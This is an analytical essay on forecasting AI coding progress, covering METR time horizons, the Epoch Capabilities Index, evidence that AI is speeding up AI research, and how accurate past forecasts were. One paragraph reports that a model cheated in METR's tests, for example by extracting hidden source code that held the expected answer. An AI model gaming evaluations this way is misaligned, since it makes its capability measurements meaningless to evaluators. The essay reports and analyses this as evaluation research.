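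The leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which probably makes the doubling time since 2023 look shorter. But the stretch can't explain the fast growth afterwards. In Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

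### Projecting from November 2025

If growth is exponential, the horizon after *m* months is the starting horizon times 2<sup>*m*/*d*</sup>, where *d* is the doubling time in months. Opus 4.5, the leader in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours. A year later, the best horizon would be about 16 hours with a doubling time of 7 months, or about 50 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

The starting point of the projection is uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes (about 2.8 to 12 hours), and the projection multiplies any error in the starting estimate.

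| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Projection from 5 hours | Projection from 2.8 to 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 16 hours | 9 to 40 hours |
| 131 days | 2.8 | 35 hours | 20 to 84 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 50 hours | 29 to 122 hours |

In November 2026, according to Faisal, recent models including GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a human about a work week. If that means 40 hours, it is two and a half times the slow projection and slightly below the fast one. Going from 5 hours to 40 takes three doublings. Specific Labs had already tested GPT-6 Astra by September, so the doublings took ten months, or one every 3.3 months, compared with one every four months if they had taken a full year.

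This favors the shorter doubling times, but one comparison isn't conclusive. Faisal gives neither an exact horizon nor an interval for GPT-6 Astra, and the new suite has different tasks from the one that produced the 5-hour figure. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was near the top of its interval, even a 7-month doubling time would lead to a horizon of a work week.

METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data for models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise ever more steeply towards a fixed date. An S-shaped curve would also look exponential at first, before levelling off. METR rejects it because there is no slowdown in the data yet, and without one, tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. The exponential is therefore the best summary of the past, but the fit alone can't be used to predict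 when the trend will end.

The choice of doubling time matters more the further ahead one projects. After one year, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a projection about three times as large as a doubling time of 7 months. After two years, it is more than nine times as large, at about 500 hours (roughly three months of full-time work) compared with 54 hours.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

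A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

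The human times for long tasks are mostly estimates. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Faisal reports that most human times in the November suite are also estimates.

METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. In a late November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in these times, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

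The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all human times are twice what they should be, every horizon is also twice what it should be, and the slope of the line stays the same. So the pace of growth is better established than the horizon of any one model. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope, however. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for those tasks would be too short, and growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

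Cheating by models can make the time-horizon estimate almost meaningless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating runs as failures, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. A cheating run leaves open whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR regarded none of the three estimates as robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend itself.

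The concept of a time horizon may start to fail at a week or more. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split a typical one-hour debugging job, because each action depends on everything before it, but they can split a month-long project into parts such as a checkout flow and an inventory panel. If every long project could be broken into shorter tasks, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole project might take two months. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need.

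### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability, without using data on how long tasks take humans. No model has taken all the tests, and old and new models have often taken different ones. To compare them, Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, where students may also sit different exams.

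Scores on different benchmarks can be compared if some models have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose an old model scores 40% on one benchmark and a new model scores 40% on another. We can't tell from these two scores which model is better. But if a third model scores 90% on the first benchmark and 15% on the second, the second must be much harder, so the new model ranks well above the old one.

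Epoch AI estimates each model's capability, *C*, and each benchmark's difficulty, *D*, from all the available scores at once. The expected score follows a logistic curve of the same kind as METR's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

The slope *a* differs between benchmarks. A steep slope means a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so the benchmark will soon saturate. Because the curve flattens near the ceiling, going from 90% to 95% on any one benchmark takes nearly four times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 55%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the resulting series to make simple forecasts and detect sudden accelerations.

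Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index's scale, whose units are arbitrary, is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, scores 150. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would have risen from 150 in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, to about 168 in November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and a week later Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. Both models were therefore about five months ahead of the trend.

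Scores for the same model can shift as Epoch AI adds new results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* listed GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The November newsletter listed GPT-6 Astra at 169. A difference of two or three points is therefore a poor reason to prefer one model over another.

The general score can also rank models in the wrong order for programmers. Lee calculated a separate index from software engineering benchmarks alone, which put Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, 167 to 164. Coding ability may also be improving at a different pace from general ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

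A steady gain of 14 ECI points a year does not mean that models improve by the same amount each year in the everyday sense. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that such a claim needs a scale like Celsius, on which each extra degree is the same amount of extra heat, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. The time horizon appears to grow exponentially and the ECI linearly, yet both can describe the same progress. If the horizon doubles about three times a year while the ECI gains 14 points, each doubling corresponds to four or five points. Analysts use such conversions to estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't measured.

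### Clean tasks and ordinary work

Both scales depend on tasks that software can score, and such tasks are more clearly defined than most work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with full instructions and a clear test of success. Ordinary jobs often involve other people, knowledge nobody has written down, and goals open to interpretation. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of automatically. The November 2026 update includes some tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on those too.

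Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI for real research. According to Faisal's summary, the horizons at 80% success were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. In Naam's comparison, estimates converted from the same models' ECI scores were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

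The converted figures are not METR measurements, so the conversion may explain some of the gap. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff assign are impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal at an 80% threshold. Suppose 15% of requests to the model with a 10-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 are impossible whatever their length, perhaps because the agent lacks access to a file. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the model must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon drops from 2 hours to about 24 minutes, while its 50% horizon drops only from 10 hours to 6.6.

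However, a fixed share of impossible requests would shorten the horizon by the same factor for every model, so it could not explain slower growth. Staff may have started handing over vaguer work as the models improved, which would hold the internal figures down. Or progress on ordinary work may really be slower than progress on tasks with a clear test. Faisal says that in the week of METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

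## Will the pace hold, rise or fall?

Extending METR's trend line into 2027 assumes that the inputs behind past growth will keep growing and will keep improving coding ability as much as before. The first of the four main inputs is computation, which companies use to train models, run them and test new ideas. The second is better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same computation. The third is training tasks for reinforcement learning, mostly ones that software can grade. The fourth is research labor, which used to come only from people and now also comes from AI models that write and run experiments.

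Progress can continue at the same pace even if one input stalls for years, as long as another makes up for it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

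Compute is the easiest input to count, but it may not have contributed most to recent progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in ability in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated, and some of them advanced the frontier. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

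"Algorithms" in this broad sense include better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, far below frontier scale, where the relative contributions of data and recipes could be different.

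### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The main argument for faster progress is that AI is taking over part of the research. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal records and held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), these records covered benchmark results, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

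Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. That range is a judgement, not a statistical interval. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

Most of the evidence METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed assumptions such as how difficulty is distributed across tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4.

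Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR told readers where a redaction mattered to its conclusions. Outsiders can check the 1.9 figure, which is sensitive to assumptions, but they have to trust METR that the redacted evidence supports the same conclusion.

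METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, the same company without AI's help would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought that factors other than AI, though not faster growth in training compute, had probably played a large part in late 2025. The interviews support both explanations. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

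In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Ability grows through both training compute and algorithms. If each contributed half of past growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of growth. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times the labour. Her range for the increase in labour is 4 to 9 times, or about 10 once she allows for the easiest discoveries running out.

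In October, Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But they were answering informal Slack polls with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for the training run. Kaplan's account would also lower the requirement. If algorithms contributed 80% of past growth, they would need to improve only 2.25 times as fast, which takes about five times the labour.

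Even that is more than some close observers thought likely in the spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, considered a fourfold speed-up of labour very unlikely and said it would be a reason to expect transformative AI much sooner. Either AI's help grew very quickly over the summer, or something else explains more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

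Anthropic may have sped up because it was catching up. In November 2026 nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores didn't make a similar change until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and the frontier as a whole isn't moving four times as fast as it was before 2024. On this reading, Anthropic got the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. That would fit the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. It wouldn't imply a slowdown, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted, but it would remove the reason to expect the pace to keep rising.

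Another possibility is a single large jump with Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that this model may have used more compute than the trend would predict, in which case progress would return to a slower pace with later models. A jump alone is less likely, because the unreleased models' scores kept climbing steeply afterwards. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits METR's published points quite well.

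### The sudden improvement in pretraining

In November 2026 OpenAI published its own evidence of acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a part of OpenAI's code base that the company kept out of the training data. The loss falls as a model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

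In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Researchers would normally expect the fall to slow, because each further tenfold increase in compute tends to reduce the loss by less than the one before.

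There are reasons to doubt the shape of the curve. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. It also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. The blog's author doubts this but can't rule it out. Nobody can check the jump against Anthropic's figures, because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word (Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

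Even if the jump is real, it may come from OpenAI clearing a backlog. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described the model released around the time of the jump as two years of research coming to fruition. If so, ordinary human work could explain the rapid improvement, which should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Pachocki instead expects that AI could help produce a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. The loss (prediction error) of OpenAI's next few models should show which view is closer to the truth.

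### What could slow progress down

Early in 2026, some forecasters expected growth to slow because scaling reinforcement learning further would require much more compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by another 83%, and the one after that multiplies it by five and a half. So companies can scale reinforcement learning very quickly while it is a small share of the total, but afterwards only about as fast as their total compute. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that the period of rapid scaling would give the long-run trend a one-time boost of less than a year. In the early-2026 version of the argument, doubling times would return to about seven months by the end of 2026 or during 2027.

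The results from 2026 count against a sudden slowdown, because the best horizon reached about 40 hours, well above what a seven-month doubling time would have given. A gradual slowdown is harder to rule out. If the doubling time had lengthened steadily from 3.5 to 7 months over the year, the horizon would have reached about 30 hours, which is hard to distinguish from 40 using METR's tasks. The Epoch index is better evidence against a gradual slowdown, because the best models were about five months ahead of its trend in November.

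The argument may still be right about reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the forecasters had little reason to expect much help from pretraining. Pretraining then revived, which could have made up for fading gains elsewhere. If gw is right about the backlog, the slowdown may still come, but later than predicted.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against the worry that newer models do better mainly by using more computation per task, which would make them too expensive to run. A commenter there proposes checking whether the cost of running a task is doubling faster than the time horizon. If it isn't, longer tasks are not getting more expensive relative to the human work they replace.

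Chips and power limit total compute. Companies have been building gigawatt data-centre campuses, each drawing about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. A few more years of growth at the recent rate would cost trillions of dollars. Money has not run short so far. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

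In *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, Joel Becker of METR (2025) asks how a slowdown in compute growth around 2028 would affect time horizons if ability depends proportionally on compute. He considers a task that takes a person a month (about 160 hours). Starting from a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, models would reach that length by mid-2027 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and by January 2028 with one of 7 months. A slowdown in 2028 would come too late to change either date. But if doubling times doubled in January 2028, models would reach tasks that take a person a year (2,000 hours) about six months late on the faster path, in early 2029, and about two years late on the slower one, in 2032.

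Training tasks may become scarce before chips do. Jimenez and colleagues could use only about one in forty of the pull requests they collected for SWE-bench, and those were mostly small fixes. Few projects that take a person months come with a reliable automatic test, and an agent that spends days on one attempt gets only one grade to learn from. Epoch AI found a possible sign that progress depends on what models practice. Three of its measures of ability accelerated, but a fourth, based on the benchmark WeirdML V2, rose at a steady rate. In WeirdML a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. If training explains the difference, progress on vague or hard-to-grade work could stay slow while scores on checkable tasks rise quickly.

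Companies or governments could also slow progress on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so in September 2026 (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below certain levels of pretraining loss until they can monitor their models better. This might not limit coding ability for long, because developers could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure.

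### Three curves through the same points

A forecaster who accepts all the measurements still has to choose a curve. Rounded, the best measured horizons were about 1 hour in February 2025, 5 hours in November 2025 and 40 hours in November 2026. Each of these three curves passes close to all of them:

- An exponential with a doubling time of 4 months.
- A faster-than-exponential curve, on which each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before. This could happen if better models speed up the research that produces their successors.
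- An S-shaped curve that levels off at 200 hours, for example because training tasks run out.

| Date | S-shaped | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 0.9 hours | 1.1 hours | 1.3 hours |
| November 2025 | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| November 2026 | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| May 2027 | 88 hours | 113 hours | 129 hours |
| November 2027 | 142 hours | 320 hours | 470 hours |
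| November 2028 | 192 hours | 2,560 hours | 9,500 hours |

The curves' past values differ by far less than METR's uncertainty. Its interval for Opus 4.5, for example, ran from 2.8 to 12 hours. Even in May 2027, nobody could tell the curves apart. By November 2028, their values range from about five weeks of human work to nearly five years.

The ceiling of 200 hours is arbitrary, and a ceiling of 2,000 hours would fit the same points. Analysts also can't choose between curves by how well they fit past data, because a more flexible curve always fits at least as well. As a comment on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out, adding a bend to a straight line lets an analyst hit the last point exactly.

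The most useful observation would be how long the time horizon takes to double twice more, from 40 hours to 160. That takes 8 months on the exponential curve, 7 on the faster one and almost 15 on the S-shaped one. A horizon still well short of 160 hours in late 2027 would therefore be evidence for a ceiling. Telling the other two curves apart would take longer, unless data from inside the companies showed research speeding up again. To measure horizons this long, METR would need enough tasks of several hundred hours, with reliable data on how long people take to do them.

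Horizons could jump suddenly if Cotra is right that very long projects mostly break into shorter tasks. Suppose a 160-hour project splits into eight 20-hour pieces, and an agent succeeds at each piece 80% of the time. With one attempt per piece, the project succeeds 17% of the time. If tests catch every failure and the agent can make up to three independent attempts at each piece, the project succeeds 94% of the time. The measured horizon would rise past 160 hours even though the agent's success rate per attempt had not changed.

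This arithmetic is optimistic, because agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks and large projects may not divide so cleanly. A sudden rise in horizons would therefore be weak evidence that models had started to improve faster. Testers could check by giving the same model each piece separately.

### Forecasts still open in December 2026

Most of the open forecasts concern the automation of AI research, which includes much more than coding. Their dates differ by about five years.

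| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Kwa, METR | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development in about 2032 |
| Ajeya Cotra, METR | February 2026 | 10% chance of full automation by the end of 2026, and much more likely in the next three to five years |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | 60% chance of recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) by the end of 2028 |
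| Benjamin Todd | November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and plausibly comes near full automation by the end of 2027 |

Kwa's date in METR's *Notes* comes from a model with only eight parameters, and he made the forecast before Claude Mythos Preview and the METR assessment. By July he was arguing that coding agents alone plausibly made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He started from Anthropic's report that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain.

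According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Todd reached his dates by extending a trend in Anthropic's internal data. This method assumes that the last parts of research will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. METR's interviews give some reason to doubt that, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But researchers did see "signs of life", and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

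According to Cotra, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year of November 2026 if the acceleration compounds, with each better model speeding up work on the next. At least one recent forecast was too low. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic implies about 1.7.

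## How accurate have forecasts of coding ability been?

Many older forecasts can now be checked, though it is too early to check those for 2027 and later. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress on benchmarks, often by only a few months' worth. Their forecasts of how much people would pay for AI have been further off.

### Before 2025

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times since 2016. One question was when AI would write short, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. The median answer was around 2024 in the 2016 survey, around 2027 in 2022, and around 2025 in 2023.

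Nobody can say exactly when AI succeeded, but Copilot could write a function from its name and description in mid-2021, as Howard found, and GPT-4 could write a quicksort on request in 2023. The 2016 forecast was therefore slightly too late, and the 2022 forecast was about four years too late, even though Copilot had been out for a year when the researchers made it.

A tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one, was broader. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned it in 2019 and later published an analysis of the 69 questions, out of 111, that had clear answers by June 2023. Each forecast was a probability distribution, so the analyst could find the percentile where the true value fell. Taken together, the true values for the 69 questions were spread evenly across the percentiles, as you would expect from unbiased forecasts.

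That even spread combined errors in opposite directions. Forecasters underestimated how fast scores on AI benchmarks would rise, and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that difference.

The tournament is only indirect evidence about coding, because its benchmarks included tests of text and image processing. Most of the questions also resolved before GPT-4's release or very soon after. The forecasts were mediocre. About 70% beat a guess that spread probability evenly over the possible range, but their average score was well below Metaculus's usual level, despite the prize money.

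### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The best record of coding forecasts comes from the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Starting in late 2024, it collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI later published an analysis written with the organizers.

The AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of experts. 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The respondents were probably more inclined than most people to expect fast progress.

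| Question | Figure at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
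| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. "After o3" means after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while people were still submitting forecasts.

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. On RE-Bench, the code that a model starts from scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. The actual result was 1.13. Some of the forecast's accuracy was luck, because that result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. A few respondents predicted more than 1.82, which is roughly the highest possible score.

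The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, which is a large error near the top of the scale. Respondents expected the best model to fail 12% of the tasks, and it failed 19%. Some had argued that reasoning models suited this kind of task, that companies tuned their models for this benchmark, or that scores usually rise quickly once they pass 50%. Epoch AI thinks these arguments are all broadly right and finds the error slightly puzzling. It doubts that flawed tasks held scores down, though OpenAI's later audit suggests that they could have.

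The respondents' timing was close. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, so a model reached 88% at most about four months later than they expected, though remembered solutions may have contributed to that score.

The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents called the test hard without looking at how fast scores were rising. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. This second group misjudged what companies would publish rather than what their models could do, a mistake that could affect any forecast of self-reported scores.

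Expecting powerful AI soon made little difference to accuracy. People who expected it by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than other forecasters did. They were slightly less accurate overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Starting from an old figure

Some of the survey's errors came from its starting figures. The organizers first listed an Amazon coding agent's 55% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified. By the time they updated their figures several weeks later, o3 had reached 71.7%. Some respondents who gave low forecasts were still reasoning from 55%.

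Suppose a respondent who started from 55% expected a rise to 80%. On a logistic curve like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same gain in ability takes a model from 71.7% to about 89%, so a starting score that is 17 points too low makes this forecast 9 points too low. The survey's median forecast of 88% was too high even though some respondents started from 55%, so respondents expected more growth than the median suggests.

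For revenue, an outdated baseline made the forecast error worse. The listed $4.7 billion used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, while Epoch AI puts the total at about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the listed figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. In terms of ratios, the old baseline and underestimated growth each explain about half of the miss.

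Epoch AI attributes more of the error to respondents underestimating growth. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct baseline gives only $19.2 billion. Some respondents may also have confused annualized revenue with the year's total, which is lower when a company is growing. But only two of the 33 written explanations were clearly about the yearly total, and respondents who simply multiplied the listed figure would have reached the same answer either way.

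Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made similar errors. She writes in a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated nearly every benchmark and predicted revenue of about $17 billion. In the Metaculus tournament, benchmark scores had exceeded the forecasts and economic measures had not. By 2025 the pattern had reversed, at least for coding and revenue.

Forecasters can also overreact to new results. Before o3, the median forecast for FrontierMath was around 30% below the eventual score. Then, less than two months after the test's release, o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%, and the median forecast afterwards was around 10% too high.

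### Forecasts for 2025 that were too high

In April 2025 a group of forecasters released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research. They forecast that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025. In August, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario appeared.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an assessment from early October, is more favorable to the forecast. It counts Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 82% from the end of September and concludes that progress was weeks behind the forecast. Readers objected that this score depended on running many attempts in parallel and having a scoring model choose among them. One reader calculated that even if such scores count, the best score had risen 12 points in six months, while the scenario needed 15 points in five.

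The same reader noticed that scores of this kind had risen by only 1.8 points in the previous four months. At that rate, they would reach 85% in nearly seven months, around the end of April 2026. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% that month. The reader's date was about right, but extrapolating from a slow period gave a score almost nine points too low.

Ten forecasters on Metaculus were further off. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025) shows their answers to a question from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team. In February 2025, their median forecast for the best score at the end of the year was 94.2%, about 13 points too high. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from 90.5% to 96.9%. Broken tasks probably limit scores to 94% or lower, so the median forecast required a model to solve practically every valid task within ten months.

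Some expectations for time horizons in 2025 were also too high. Another commenter in the discussion that tdo began said that a faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at 4 hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, between a fifth and a sixth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio held for Claude Opus 4.5, the leader at the end of the year, its 80% horizon was just under an hour, less than a quarter of the curve's figure.

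ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, mainly because companies were expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. GPT-5, which came out that month, managed 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours the following February, about half a year behind that fast scenario.

A co-author of *AI 2027* has said that the scenario was faster than the authors' median expectation, so they should have expected a modest delay. Being a few months late in 2025 is also weak evidence about the scenario's later stages, because several readers who doubted those stages had expected roughly the same scores for 2025.

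### A forecast from a formula

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a statistical method instead of people's judgement. They began with Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. The site turns these choices into an Elo rating, as in chess, where a higher number means that a player wins more often. The method then has two steps:

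1. Fit a straight line to the ratings of the best models by release date, and extend it to get the expected rating of the best model at a future date.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts a model's rating into its benchmark score, and apply it to the expected rating.

Forecasting through ratings helps because ratings have no upper limit. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through past scores is useless near the top.

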